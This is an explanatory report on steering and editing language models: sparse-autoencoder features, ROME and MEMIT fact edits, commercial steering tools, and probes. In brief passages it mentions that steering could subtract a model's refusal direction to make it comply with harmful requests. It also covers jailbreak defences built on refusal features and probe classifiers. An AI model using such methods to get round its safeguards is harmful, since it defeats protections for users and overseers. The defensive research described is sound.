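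### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that when they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had labelled the feature only from texts on which it fired, then forced it on in a conversation where it was inactive. The model's behaviour changed in a way that matched the label, which is good evidence that the feature influences the model's output as well as reflecting its input.

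The demonstration showed that a clamp can strongly influence the topic of a model's output, but it showed little about fine control. A travel company might want its assistant to mention the bridge to tourists who ask what to see in San Francisco, but a clamp holds the feature at the same value even when the question is about income tax. Clamping the feature at ten times its natural maximum also left the model confused about what it was. The researchers chose features with simple interpretations, and they presented individual outputs without reporting how often each edit worked.

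In an example with a narrower effect, they gave the model a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped a feature that normally fires on functions that add. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. In their most impressive edit, they set the code-error feature to a large negative value and added an extra prompt symbol at the end of the text. The model then rewrote a faulty program without its mistake, but they note that this result depended on details of the prompt.

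### Dictionaries that change

The loss has no term for concepts. Suppose that many of the shop's replies have states close to (1, 2), both cautious and formal. A single feature pointing in that direction could rebuild the state with a value of about 2.14, at a loss of 0.44 instead of 0.58. If the dictionary had room for such a feature, training would tend to create it. An engineer who raised it would increase both caution and formality, as she did with the steering vector.

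The features a dictionary contains depend on its size. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. This splitting gives users finer control over particular aspects of the city, but to steer toward the city as a whole they must work out which features to combine, because no single feature represents it. A larger dictionary can also contain features for concepts that a smaller one lacks, such as a group of earthquake features that had no counterpart among the million features in the smallest dictionary.

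Even the largest dictionary lacked features for some concepts the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, but rare ones often didn't. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Their largest had about 12 million, because some 65 per cent of its 34 million features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Caution about refunds is presumably much rarer in text than either caution or refunds, so the shop owner might not find a feature for it. The model could still represent it by combining several features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

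The same size and the same data don't guarantee the same features either. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for part of one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared between seeds. TopK autoencoders varied more across seeds than those trained with the penalty in the loss above. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but shouldn't be taken for a complete list of the features the model really uses.

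In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as present in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or very few. The stable features included ones for single words, phrases and broader concepts, while the unstable ones more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Erasing stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions far more than erasing unstable ones, even when the researchers erased four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely those fire.

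This makes the instability less serious than the 30 per cent figure suggests, at least for a small, old model. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, but each run divides it differently. They pooled features from several runs and kept the most reproducible ones to build a more stable dictionary, nearly as accurate as an ordinary one.

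Stability doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful, however. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which autoencoders trained on randomly initialised networks still produced features with plausible labels. An engineer's note that she clamped feature 31,164,353 is useless unless it identifies the exact dictionary the number came from, because the same number in another dictionary refers to an unrelated feature.

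### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

A strongly active feature may have little to do with what the model writes next. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". They removed the active features one at a time and measured how much each removal reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two most important features represented sadness and a wish to be alone. The features with the highest average activation included one for the word "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and one for the word "alone", but these two were less useful for explaining the answer.

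Arad and colleagues turned this distinction into a method for choosing features. They call a feature an input feature if it mainly captures patterns in the text the model reads, and an output feature if it has an understandable effect on the text the model writes. In one of Google's Gemma 2 models, a feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Raising it to moderate strength had no useful effect on how the model continued "She saw a", and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 was associated with "hair". At the right strength, it led the model to write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model only repeated "hair".

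To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers first multiply a feature's direction by the model's final table of weights, as if the feature acted directly on the token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote. The researchers then raise the feature strongly while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measure how far the most favoured of those tokens rises in rank and probability. This gives the output score, which takes one run of the model per feature. An input score measures how many of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly are among the same 20.

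Features with high input scores were concentrated in the first half of the network, and those with high output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both. One that did was associated with the word "contact" and fired on it, but when the researchers amplified the feature, the model kept writing "lenses", which often follows "contact". A feature that detects a word can lead the model to continue from that word without writing it.

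Choosing features by output score made steering more effective. Without this selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 expected tokens. When the researchers kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4, whereas discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. On the AxBench tests, they report two to three times the score that Wu and colleagues obtained with autoencoder features. Part of that gain arose because they reran the test and got higher scores even before selection. In the rerun, selection raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

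Selecting features also raises the average result by leaving out the failures. A threshold as low as 0.01 excluded about 60 per cent of the features Arad and colleagues sampled. If the only feature for the owner's concept is among those, she learns that it's a poor choice but doesn't get a better one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Engineers often pick the features whose values correlate best with the behaviour they want, but its experiments show that this isn't the most effective choice. Features whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbours, which may be pieces of a split concept, could improve the selection.

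An engineer still has to find a suitable steering strength for each feature. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which features would need the most steering from the dictionary alone, without running the model. They measured how crowded each direction's surroundings are and how similar its closest neighbours are. These measures ranked features moderately well, with an absolute correlation of up to 0.546. On Qwen3-8B, they helped to predict whether a feature would respond at all, but not how much steering the responsive features needed. The predictions weakened in the deeper layers of both models. An engineer could use these measures to skip unpromising features, but would still have to test the rest.

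### Building the concepts into the model

Guide Labs, the company that objects to reverse-engineering finished models, avoids searching for most concepts by naming them before training. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces an 8-billion-weight language model built this way. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can generate several at a time. A concept module between the model's last layer and the table that produces token scores divides the activation into three parts. One part contains about 33,000 named concepts, another contains about 100,000 that the model forms without labels during training, and the third holds whatever is left.

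To get the names, the company built a system called Atlas. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how it extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into the 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. They range from broad subjects such as sports to specific ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and include matters of style such as sarcasm. During training, the model must predict both the text and these labels. It then computes the score of each token $y$ as a sum:

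$$z_{y} = \sum_{c} \phi_{c}(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_{c}(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the contribution of the remainder. If a concept adds 1.2 to the score of "landlord" and an engineer doubles the concept, the score rises by exactly 1.2. She can calculate this before running anything, as with a hook after the last layer of an ordinary model. The exactness covers a single prediction. Once a different token enters the text, the earlier layers compute new concept values from it, and nothing in the design makes those layers readable.

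Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates such an edit by injecting a concept for tenant-landlord law into a reply to "Things to do before you start". But the unlabelled concepts need interpreting afterwards, as an autoencoder's features do. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists some the company has identified, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken text encoding.

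The company has changed its account of how the concept module affects performance. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) said in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the method worked "without sacrificing performance". The later paper compares models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power and reports a small penalty that doesn't grow with scale. The module takes up 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's weights. On average, the model comes within about 10 per cent of the benchmark performance of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison mixes the effect of the module with the effect of less training, so the comparison of models with and without the module is better evidence of the penalty.

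Guide Labs also reports that the concept module supplies over 84 per cent of the contribution to token scores, and that removing the remainder has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The 84 per cent includes unlabelled concepts, so the named ones may account for considerably less. The company also tested how well the model detects its named concepts, and a passage containing a concept scored higher than one without it in 96.2 per cent of comparisons.

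All these figures come from Guide Labs. No independent replication seems to have appeared, although outsiders could attempt one because the company has released the weights. In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, one reader objects that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable while the named concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The post doesn't test this objection, and the additive design partly answers it, since every concept value feeds directly into the scores. But a value may also represent something its name doesn't cover. Guide Labs acknowledges this problem, known as concept leakage, and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The company could predict exactly how raising that concept would affect each token's score, but the person who raised it would still be changing something the label doesn't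 mention.

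## Can a single stored fact be changed on its own?

Raising a concept such as caution is meant to affect many answers, but sometimes a company wants to correct one fact and leave everything else alone. Suppose that the shop sells kettles made by a large manufacturer, Kestrel, which has just replaced its chief executive, Anna Berg, with David Okoro. The language model learned about both people in training and still names Berg. In a database, the correction takes one line:

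`UPDATE companies SET chief_executive = 'David Okoro' WHERE name = 'Kestrel'`

Afterwards, a search for the company that Okoro runs finds Kestrel. A query for the university where Kestrel's chief executive studied returns Okoro's university instead of Berg's. The entries for other companies don't change. One change is enough because every query reads the same field. An edited language model would have to pass four similar tests: a paraphrase ("Who runs Kestrel?"), a reversed question ("Which company does David Okoro run?"), a question that depends on the fact ("Where did Kestrel's chief executive study?") and an unrelated question, such as who runs a rival firm.

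### Treating a layer as a store of keys and values

The best-known editing method, ROME, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It changes one table of weights, $W$, in the part of a middle layer that processes each token separately. The table turns one list of numbers into another, which the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats the table as a memory that returns a value $Wk$ for each key $k$, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains. For the prompt "The chief executive of Kestrel is", the key is the list that enters the table at the last token of "Kestrel".

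ROME first searches for a value $v_{*}$ that makes the model answer "David Okoro". It then changes the table so that Kestrel's key $k_{*}$ produces this value:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_{*} - W k_{*})\,(C^{-1}k_{*})^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_{*})^{\top} k_{*}}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the disturbance to those keys small. Multiplying the new table by some other key $k$ shows how much the edit affects it:

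$$W'k = Wk + s\,(v_{*} - W k_{*}), \qquad s = \frac{(C^{-1}k_{*}) \cdot k}{(C^{-1}k_{*}) \cdot k_{*}}$$

The number $s$ is the share of the change that the other key receives. If keys had only two numbers and $C$ made no difference, the shares might look like this:

| Where the key comes from | Key | Share $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Kestrel" in the original prompt | (2, 1) | 1 |
| "Kestrel" in a paraphrase | (2, 0.5) | 0.9 |
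| The name of a rival company | (1, 0) | 0.4 |
| "David Okoro" | (−1, 2) | 0 |

The engineer wants a share near 1 for every paraphrase and near 0 for every rival, but the shares depend on keys the model formed in training. The edit also changes nearly every number in the table, whereas the database command changed one field.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. In each layer it looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

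$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K - V \rVert^{2} + \lambda \lVert \Delta K_{0} \rVert^{2}$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the new keys and values, and $K_{0}$ holds keys whose values should stay the same. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME insists that the new key produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts a small error. A later method, AlphaEdit, allows only changes that leave the values of the preserved keys alone. This would amount to a guarantee for those keys, but *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that AlphaEdit estimates the allowed changes from a limited sample of keys. The protection is therefore approximate, and small errors build up over successive edits.

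### Asking the four questions

An edit usually still works on rephrased questions if the engineer makes it in an early enough layer of the network. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME on GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights. When they edited layer 5, the model correctly answered 92.5 per cent of rephrased questions about the new fact. When they edited layer 20, the figure was 31.7 per cent. They suspect that a name's key depends more on the surrounding wording in later layers, which would lower the share $s$ for a paraphrase.

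The reversed question fails because it contains Okoro's name instead of Kestrel's, so the model looks up a different key. The ROME paper acknowledges that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits, and the MEMIT paper gives nearly the same example, using Tim Cook and Apple.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that prominent editing methods often fail to update the facts that follow from an edit. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the model could restate a new fact 92.5 per cent of the time but answered only 28.3 per cent of the questions that used it as a first step. To answer the question about the university, the model has to get from Kestrel to Okoro in earlier layers and from Okoro to his university in later ones. If the edit supplies Okoro too late, the layers that could have recalled his university have already run. Copying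 the edit into six layers raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent. But in a separate test, the share of facts about similar subjects that survived fell from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent, and the model's text became repetitive.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives a more detailed explanation, using models that learned new facts through fine-tuning. The models could state 97 to 100 per cent of the new facts but answered only about 30 per cent of the questions that depended on them. Not all of this failure comes from editing, because the same models had answered just over half of the corresponding questions about the old facts before the edits. Shi also examined the activation at the end of phrases equivalent to "the chief executive of Kestrel". In one model, this activation was closer to the new answer than to the old one in only 38 per cent of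 cases at the layer where the second step finishes using it. Replacing it with the activation the original model produces when it reads the new name roughly doubled accuracy, so the model could evidently do the second step but was often starting from the wrong person.

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the two activations to match. After this training, the model answered 62 to 71 per cent of the dependent questions correctly. But it retained only 46 to 66 per cent of the similar facts it had known about other subjects, such as who runs a rival company. After plain fine-tuning, it retained 26 to 42 per cent of them.

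AlphaEdit is better than MEMIT at leaving other facts unchanged, at least after a single edit. In a test of 100 separate edits in *SUIT* (2025), AlphaEdit scored 59.7 per cent on other facts about the edited subject, against 22.0 per cent for MEMIT. But on facts that follow logically from the edit, AlphaEdit scored only 21 per cent.

### How the usual test flatters an edit

Many published success rates come from a test that gives the model part of the answer. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token after being given the correct answer up to that point, regardless of what it would have written itself. Suppose the correct answer is "David Okoro", but the edited model would still begin with "Anna". The test marks that token wrong and supplies "David", and the model then predicts the next token. If it predicts "Okoro", it gets half marks for an answer that a customer would never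 have seen. The test also stops when the correct answer is complete, so it ignores anything the model would have added.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the success rate of editing depends on the test used. They collected 19,249 ordinary questions, selected those a model answered wrongly, and used six editing methods to insert the right answers, starting each edit from a fresh copy of the model. Across three models, the average success rate was 95.6 per cent under the conventional test. It fell to 38.9 per cent when the models received normal instructions and generated their own text until they stopped on their own, with another language model judging the result.

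Teacher forcing explains only part of that drop. In a controlled comparison on Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 93.0 per cent with teacher forcing and 85.1 per cent without it. Letting the model finish its own answer, instead of stopping it at the correct length, had a larger effect, lowering ROME's score from 78.3 to 55.6 per cent under the stricter judge. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated or contradicted it. One correctly gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

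Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, found a similar gap with newer methods. AlphaEdit scored 96.2 per cent with teacher forcing and 78.0 per cent when the model had to generate the exact answer itself. Even the unedited model scored 45.7 per cent with teacher forcing, compared with 18.1 per cent without it.

In another test, the models had to select either the old answer or the new one. The AlphaEdit model selected the new answer 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for the unedited model. A model edited with another method, RLEdit, selected it only 41.9 per cent of the time, even though it had generated the new answer for 72.5 per cent of the questions. An edited model can therefore produce the new answer in one setting and still favour the old one in another.

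Some recent papers also test free generation. In *KLOD* (2026), several editors scored about 99.6 per cent on the exact prompts after 3,000 edits, but only 48 to 62 per cent on paraphrases. A model can therefore write the new answer without help and still fail when the customer rewords the question, so the usual test isn't the only obstacle.

### After a thousand edits

A database can take a million corrections without the early ones affecting the later ones. ROME's creators designed it to study how models store facts, one at a time, rather than to make many corrections. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) showed that models edited repeatedly lose facts slowly at first and then break down. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ROME's success rate in realistic use was about 0.1 per cent after 1,000 successive edits.

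Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested editing methods on a more realistic stream of changes. They compared versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 questions and answers. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. Ordinary fine-tuning on each new batch of facts did better than the specialised editors, particularly when the researchers blended each new set of weights with the previous one.

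Judging by the formula for $s$, the damage accumulates because each edit slightly changes the values of other keys, and the next edit starts from the altered table. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived an upper limit on the size of the weights. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but only with the logarithm of that number if the method protects the earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does. Their method keeps a running record of past keys and computes the table that MEMIT would have produced if all the edits had arrived together. The limit then stays constant, under certain assumptions about the keys and the sizes of the changes.

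On Qwen3-8B, this method still had a success rate of 91.3 per cent after 10,000 edits, an advance over methods that fail by 2,000. The model scored 70.5 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 72.5 per cent after the first 1,000 edits. But it gave the new answer to only 49.0 per cent of paraphrases, and its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 8.8 per cent. That last figure may exaggerate the damage, because such tests may count questions the model never got right. Gu and colleagues define their measure of unrelated answers in nearly the same way, and their unedited model scored only 38.2 per cent on it.

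Undoing an edit is also difficult. Gu and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts, replaced them with false ones and then inserted the originals again. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the intended answer 79.4 per cent of the time after the first round but only 56.8 per cent after the third. The engineer could restore a saved copy of the weights, but she would lose every edit made since.

*ALOE* (2026) avoids much of the interference by giving edits separate addresses. Between 95.5 and 99.9 per cent of its edits kept working in streams of up to 1,301 edits, with almost no effect on unrelated prompts. The method is closer to adding records to a database than to rewriting a shared table.

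### Keeping the fact in a database

The shop could leave the model unchanged and store the chief executive's name in a database. When a customer asks about Kestrel, a program finds the relevant record and adds it to the prompt. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, was the most accurate in the experiments by Thede and colleagues. They stored each new question with its answer and retrieved the two entries most similar to each question the model was asked. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the original questions and 78.6 per cent on rephrased ones, and inference took at most twice as long.

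Dependent questions remained difficult. The question about the university doesn't mention Okoro, so a search for similar text may find the record about Kestrel and miss the one about his education. Thede and colleagues retrieved both necessary facts in only 10 per cent of cases, and even then the models often failed to combine them. A program could avoid the retrieval problem by looking up the chief executive first and then searching for that name, much as a database query does.

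The model may also ignore what it retrieves. When Gu and colleagues gave their unedited model a passage supporting the new answer, it chose that answer 88.5 per cent of the time, more often than the best edited model did without a passage. Editing doesn't protect against bad retrieval either. With a passage supporting the *old* answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new one only 5.9 per cent of the time, so an out-of-date press release in the shop's files could cause even an edited model to answer "Anna Berg" again.

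Editing has some practical advantages. The new fact is stored in the weights, so the model can use it without access to a database, and it takes up no space in the prompt. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) argues that external stores scale poorly because memory use and response time grow with the number of facts. However, the doubling that Thede and colleagues measured after half a million updates seems tolerable for a shop.

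The database is the better place to store a chief executive's name. The engineer can see the current value, check who changed it and restore that one record without touching the others. If the name must never be wrong, the program can also copy it from the record into the reply instead of having the model write it.

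## Which steering tools can a company use today?

A database can supply the right name, but it can't make the shop's model more cautious about refunds. Free steering software exists, and some of it is fast enough for a busy customer service department. The owner's first difficulty is getting access to the model's activations, which she needs in order to steer it.

### Who can reach the activations

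Many companies use a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The activations stay on the provider's computers, so these companies can't record them, which they would need to do to compute a steering vector, and they can't add a vector to them. This is usually the case with closed models such as GPT and Claude, whose developers keep the weights private.

A provider could technically accept a feature and a strength along with each request, as Goodfire used to do for two open-weight models. But providers have reasons to refuse. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that steering can make a model comply with harmful requests, and say that people already exploit such methods. A customer who could alter a closed model's activations could try to subtract the direction behind its refusals. Providers presumably also keep activations private because they would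 give competitors information about a model that cost a great deal to train.

A company can get access to a model's activations by using an open-weight model, but it will have fewer top models to choose from. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* cites a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which 84 of the 150 best language models were open-weight, but only one was in the top ten. The company must also run the model itself or find a host that allows hooks. An ordinary API gives no more access to an open-weight model's activations than to a closed model's.

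### Libraries for experiments

Someone who only wants to see what steering does can try it in a web browser on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of neural networks. Programmers can use nnsight, a Python library for reading and changing activations in open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes the library and a service that runs such experiments remotely on shared hardware, so researchers can study models too large for their own computers. Neuronpedia and nnsight are both mainly for research, and neither is a natural choice for running a customer service.

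IBM's AI Steerability 360 supports more kinds of steering, because it can act on the prompt, the weights, the activations and the choice of output tokens. A user puts one or more methods, which the toolkit calls controls, into a pipeline. For contrastive activation addition, the user supplies the paired examples, the layer and the strength. One command computes the vector and installs the hook, and the pipeline then generates text as an ordinary model does.

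Miehling and colleagues demonstrate this on Llama 2 7B Chat with a user who introduces herself as a researcher, states her opinion and asks whether the model agrees. The unsteered model agreed. With the sycophancy vector applied at layer 15 and a strength of −10, it replied that it had no personal opinions and that there was no consensus. The printed reply is less sycophantic, but it neither agrees nor disagrees, although the model had been asked to choose one.

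The testing tools are probably more useful to a company than the steering methods. A user defines a task, with test inputs and ways of scoring the replies, and the toolkit runs several pipelines on it. It can repeat each test to allow for random variation and try a range of steering strengths. The shop could score both caution about refunds and general helpfulness, then see how much increasing one reduces the other. It could also test combinations of methods. In one experiment on a small Qwen model, Miehling and colleagues combined PASTA, which increases the model's attention to the instructions, with a method that compares several possible continuations. The combination balanced truthfulness and informativeness better than either method alone.

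The toolkit's developers presented it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, and its licence allows commercial use. They acknowledge several limitations. The toolkit relies on a general-purpose library that runs models much more slowly than software built for serving customers, which makes large tests impractical. It can compare settings the user chooses but can't yet search for the best ones. Its tests also won't reveal side effects that nobody thought to measure.

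### Steering a model that answers customers

A company with many users normally runs its model in an inference engine, a program that handles many requests together and uses the hardware efficiently. vLLM, a popular open-source engine, gets some of its speed by leaving out features that developers use while building a model. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that vLLM doesn't let users read or change important internal values, and presents a plug-in, also from IBM, that restores this access.

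The user writes a configuration file that specifies the layers, the steering method, the strength and the location of the vector. Individual requests can override these settings, so the shop could add its caution vector to conversations about refunds but not to those about delivery. Version 1, dated 4 November 2026, also works with vLLM's CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of operations that the graphics processor can replay without the delay of issuing each one separately.

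vLLM Hook doesn't find out which vector to add or where to add it. Ko and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps, and the first, in which the developer designs the change and identifies the relevant parts of the model, is outside the project's present scope. IBM's article for general readers gives a more ambitious picture. It describes a hypothetical bank, BankingCo, whose model recommends a rival's product 1 per cent of the time. The bank uploads the mistakes, and the tool diagnoses which connections in the model caused them and applies a fix. No real bank has reported doing this, and none of the eight published use cases for version 1 traces a wrong answer to its cause. Seven of them only read the activations. The eighth adds a steering vector that the user has computed beforehand.

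According to an IBM article, several businesses use the plug-in, including an AI start-up called KRNEL, but the article doesn't explain what they use it for. Irene Ko, one of the developers, says in the article that there is "almost no additional cost". Ko and colleagues also describe the slowdown as small, but don't give a figure.

*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) does give figures. Its free library, from Zhejiang University, also runs on vLLM but concentrates on steering. The library computes or trains vectors, retrieves features from Neuronpedia and applies several vectors at once, with rules for resolving conflicts between them. It includes ready-made vectors for eight purposes, such as reducing toxic language or changing a story's style.

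Some of the examples show the risks of steering as well as its benefits. When someone asked the model to comfort a friend whose dog had died, a vector for happiness made it call the loss "a very special and joyful occasion". Xu and colleagues cite their examples as evidence of precise control, but they print only one steered reply per purpose, so readers can't tell how often each vector works.

The speed tests used a model with 1.5 billion weights on one graphics processor. The table shows tokens generated per second for replies of up to 128 tokens, with the loss of speed in brackets.

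| Steering | One request at a time | Many requests together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 10,248 |
| One vector at one layer | 60.6 (11%) | 9,194 (10%) |
| One vector at all 28 layers | 53.3 (21%) | 8,991 (12%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 44.4 (34%) | 8,307 (19%) |

Applying one vector at all layers reduced speed by 6.5 per cent for replies of up to 2,048 tokens when the engine handled many requests together. Xu and colleagues call the slowdown modest in every configuration, which is hard to accept for the 34 per cent loss. Their example code also switches CUDA graphs off. If they also switched them off when measuring the unsteered model, a company that normally uses CUDA graphs would lose more speed than the table shows.

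The library is still 10.8 and 22.3 times as fast as two older steering libraries when generating long replies to many requests at once, with steering at every layer. With one request at a time, it is only about 1.6 to 2 times as fast. Most of the advantage therefore comes from vLLM's ability to process requests together, which helps a shop with hundreds of customers online but not a researcher running one prompt.

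Adding a fixed vector should slow a large model proportionally less, because the addition is a smaller share of the computation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three steering methods at one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The unsteered model took 60.9 milliseconds per token, and all the steered versions were within about 1 per cent of that. One was faster than the unsteered model, so the differences were probably measurement noise. This test also handled one request at a time, so the result may not hold on a busy server.

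Methods that compute a new vector for each request or token take longer than fixed vectors. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) compared several methods on two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Fixed vectors added almost no delay. HyperSteer, the network that produces a vector from a written description, made processing the prompt take more than three times as long, but added no delay after that because it used the same vector for the whole reply. The paper's own method recalculates the steering for every new token. The paper estimates that better programming could reduce this method's slowdown to about 25 to 30 per cent on the smaller model and 18 to 22 per cent on the larger one.

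### What happened to Ember

From December 2024, companies could use Goodfire's Ember service to strengthen or weaken features of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B through an API. Goodfire hosted the models, so customers didn't have to run them. A function called Auto Steer let customers describe briefly the behaviour they wanted and get suggestions for which features to change and by how much, without searching the feature dictionary themselves.

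In Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, chief executive Ho proposed uses similar to the shop's. A company could serve ten groups of customers by adjusting the same features differently for each group, instead of maintaining ten prompts. A customer service agent could offer bigger discounts when the model detected that someone was angry. Ho recommended fine-tuning for teaching a model something new, since a feature can only draw on what the model already contains.

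Goodfire also advertised Ember as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. When the service detected one, it strengthened a feature for refusal. Based on its own test, Goodfire said this made the model far harder to jailbreak without affecting performance, latency or cost.

A company can no longer plan a product around Ember. Goodfire's demonstration interface and API for sparse autoencoders "have been deprecated", the usual term for software being withdrawn, according to a February 2026 note at the top of Ho's post. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in an independent API catalogue, reports that the company is moving the work behind Ember into Silico.

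Goodfire offers Silico to companies that train or fine-tune their own models. They can use it to find out what a model has learned, diagnose faults and change how the model learns. It includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. In May 2026, customers still had to request access. By August, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Thinking in Silico* described a research agent at $1,000 a month. Goodfire announced in May that it had passed an independent security audit, which may reassure customers about their data but doesn't test whether Silico improves models. Silico is much more than a shop needs if it only wants a more cautious chatbot.

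Goodfire withdrew Ember, but apparently not because it had lost the ability to steer large models. On the Latent Space podcast, its staff steered Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, by switching on a feature for Gen-Z slang while the model was running.

Other start-ups offer less to a company that already has a model. Anyone can download Guide Labs' Steerling-8B and adjust its named concepts, but the company would have to adopt that model. Resect AI was still developing its open-source tools when SiliconANGLE reported on them.

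### Watching a model instead of changing it

The clearest commercial uses of a model's internals involve probes, which detect a concept without changing the reply. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written by staff from Goodfire and the Japanese technology group Rakuten, describes a filter that searches messages to Rakuten's AI agents for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. The company can then remove these details before processing the messages further.

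A separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message in pieces of up to 128 tokens. A sparse autoencoder converts that model's layer 12 activations into feature values, which a classifier uses to predict whether each token is part of someone's personal data. Because the classifier relies on the small model's activations, the same setup could protect an agent whose main model is closed, but it cannot steer the main model.

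Rakuten couldn't use real customers' details for training, so the probes learned from machine-written messages in English and Japanese. On real messages, probes that used autoencoder features found more of the personal data than those that used raw activations. This surprised the researchers, because most earlier work had found no such advantage. Goodfire's staff told Latent Space that raw activations work better on some detection tasks.

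Goodfire reports that its probe scored 96 per cent on F1, a measure that counts both missed items and false alarms, while the same Llama model scored 51 per cent when prompted to do the task. Prompting a small model is an easy method to beat, however. An even smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when a partial match was enough. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some cases. The advantage of probes is that a company can add more of them to the same small model for other kinds of data, at little extra cost and without affecting the existing ones.

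The companies also found that their probe was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Much of the saving must come from using a small model, so the fine-tuned small model should be cheap too. Rakuten put the probes into service, which is better evidence of commercial value than a demonstration, but all the figures come from the seller and its customer.

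AI developers can run probes on their own models, which already compute the activations that the probes read. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this at Anthropic for detecting jailbreaks, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the main model's size, with almost no additional computing. Anthropic later built a system in which a probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious cases to a more thorough second stage. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a summary of recent research, reports that the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to that stage. The whole system refuses 0.05 per cent of requests, down from 0.38 per cent, and uses a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier classifier. In 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no jailbreak that worked on every kind of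 question.

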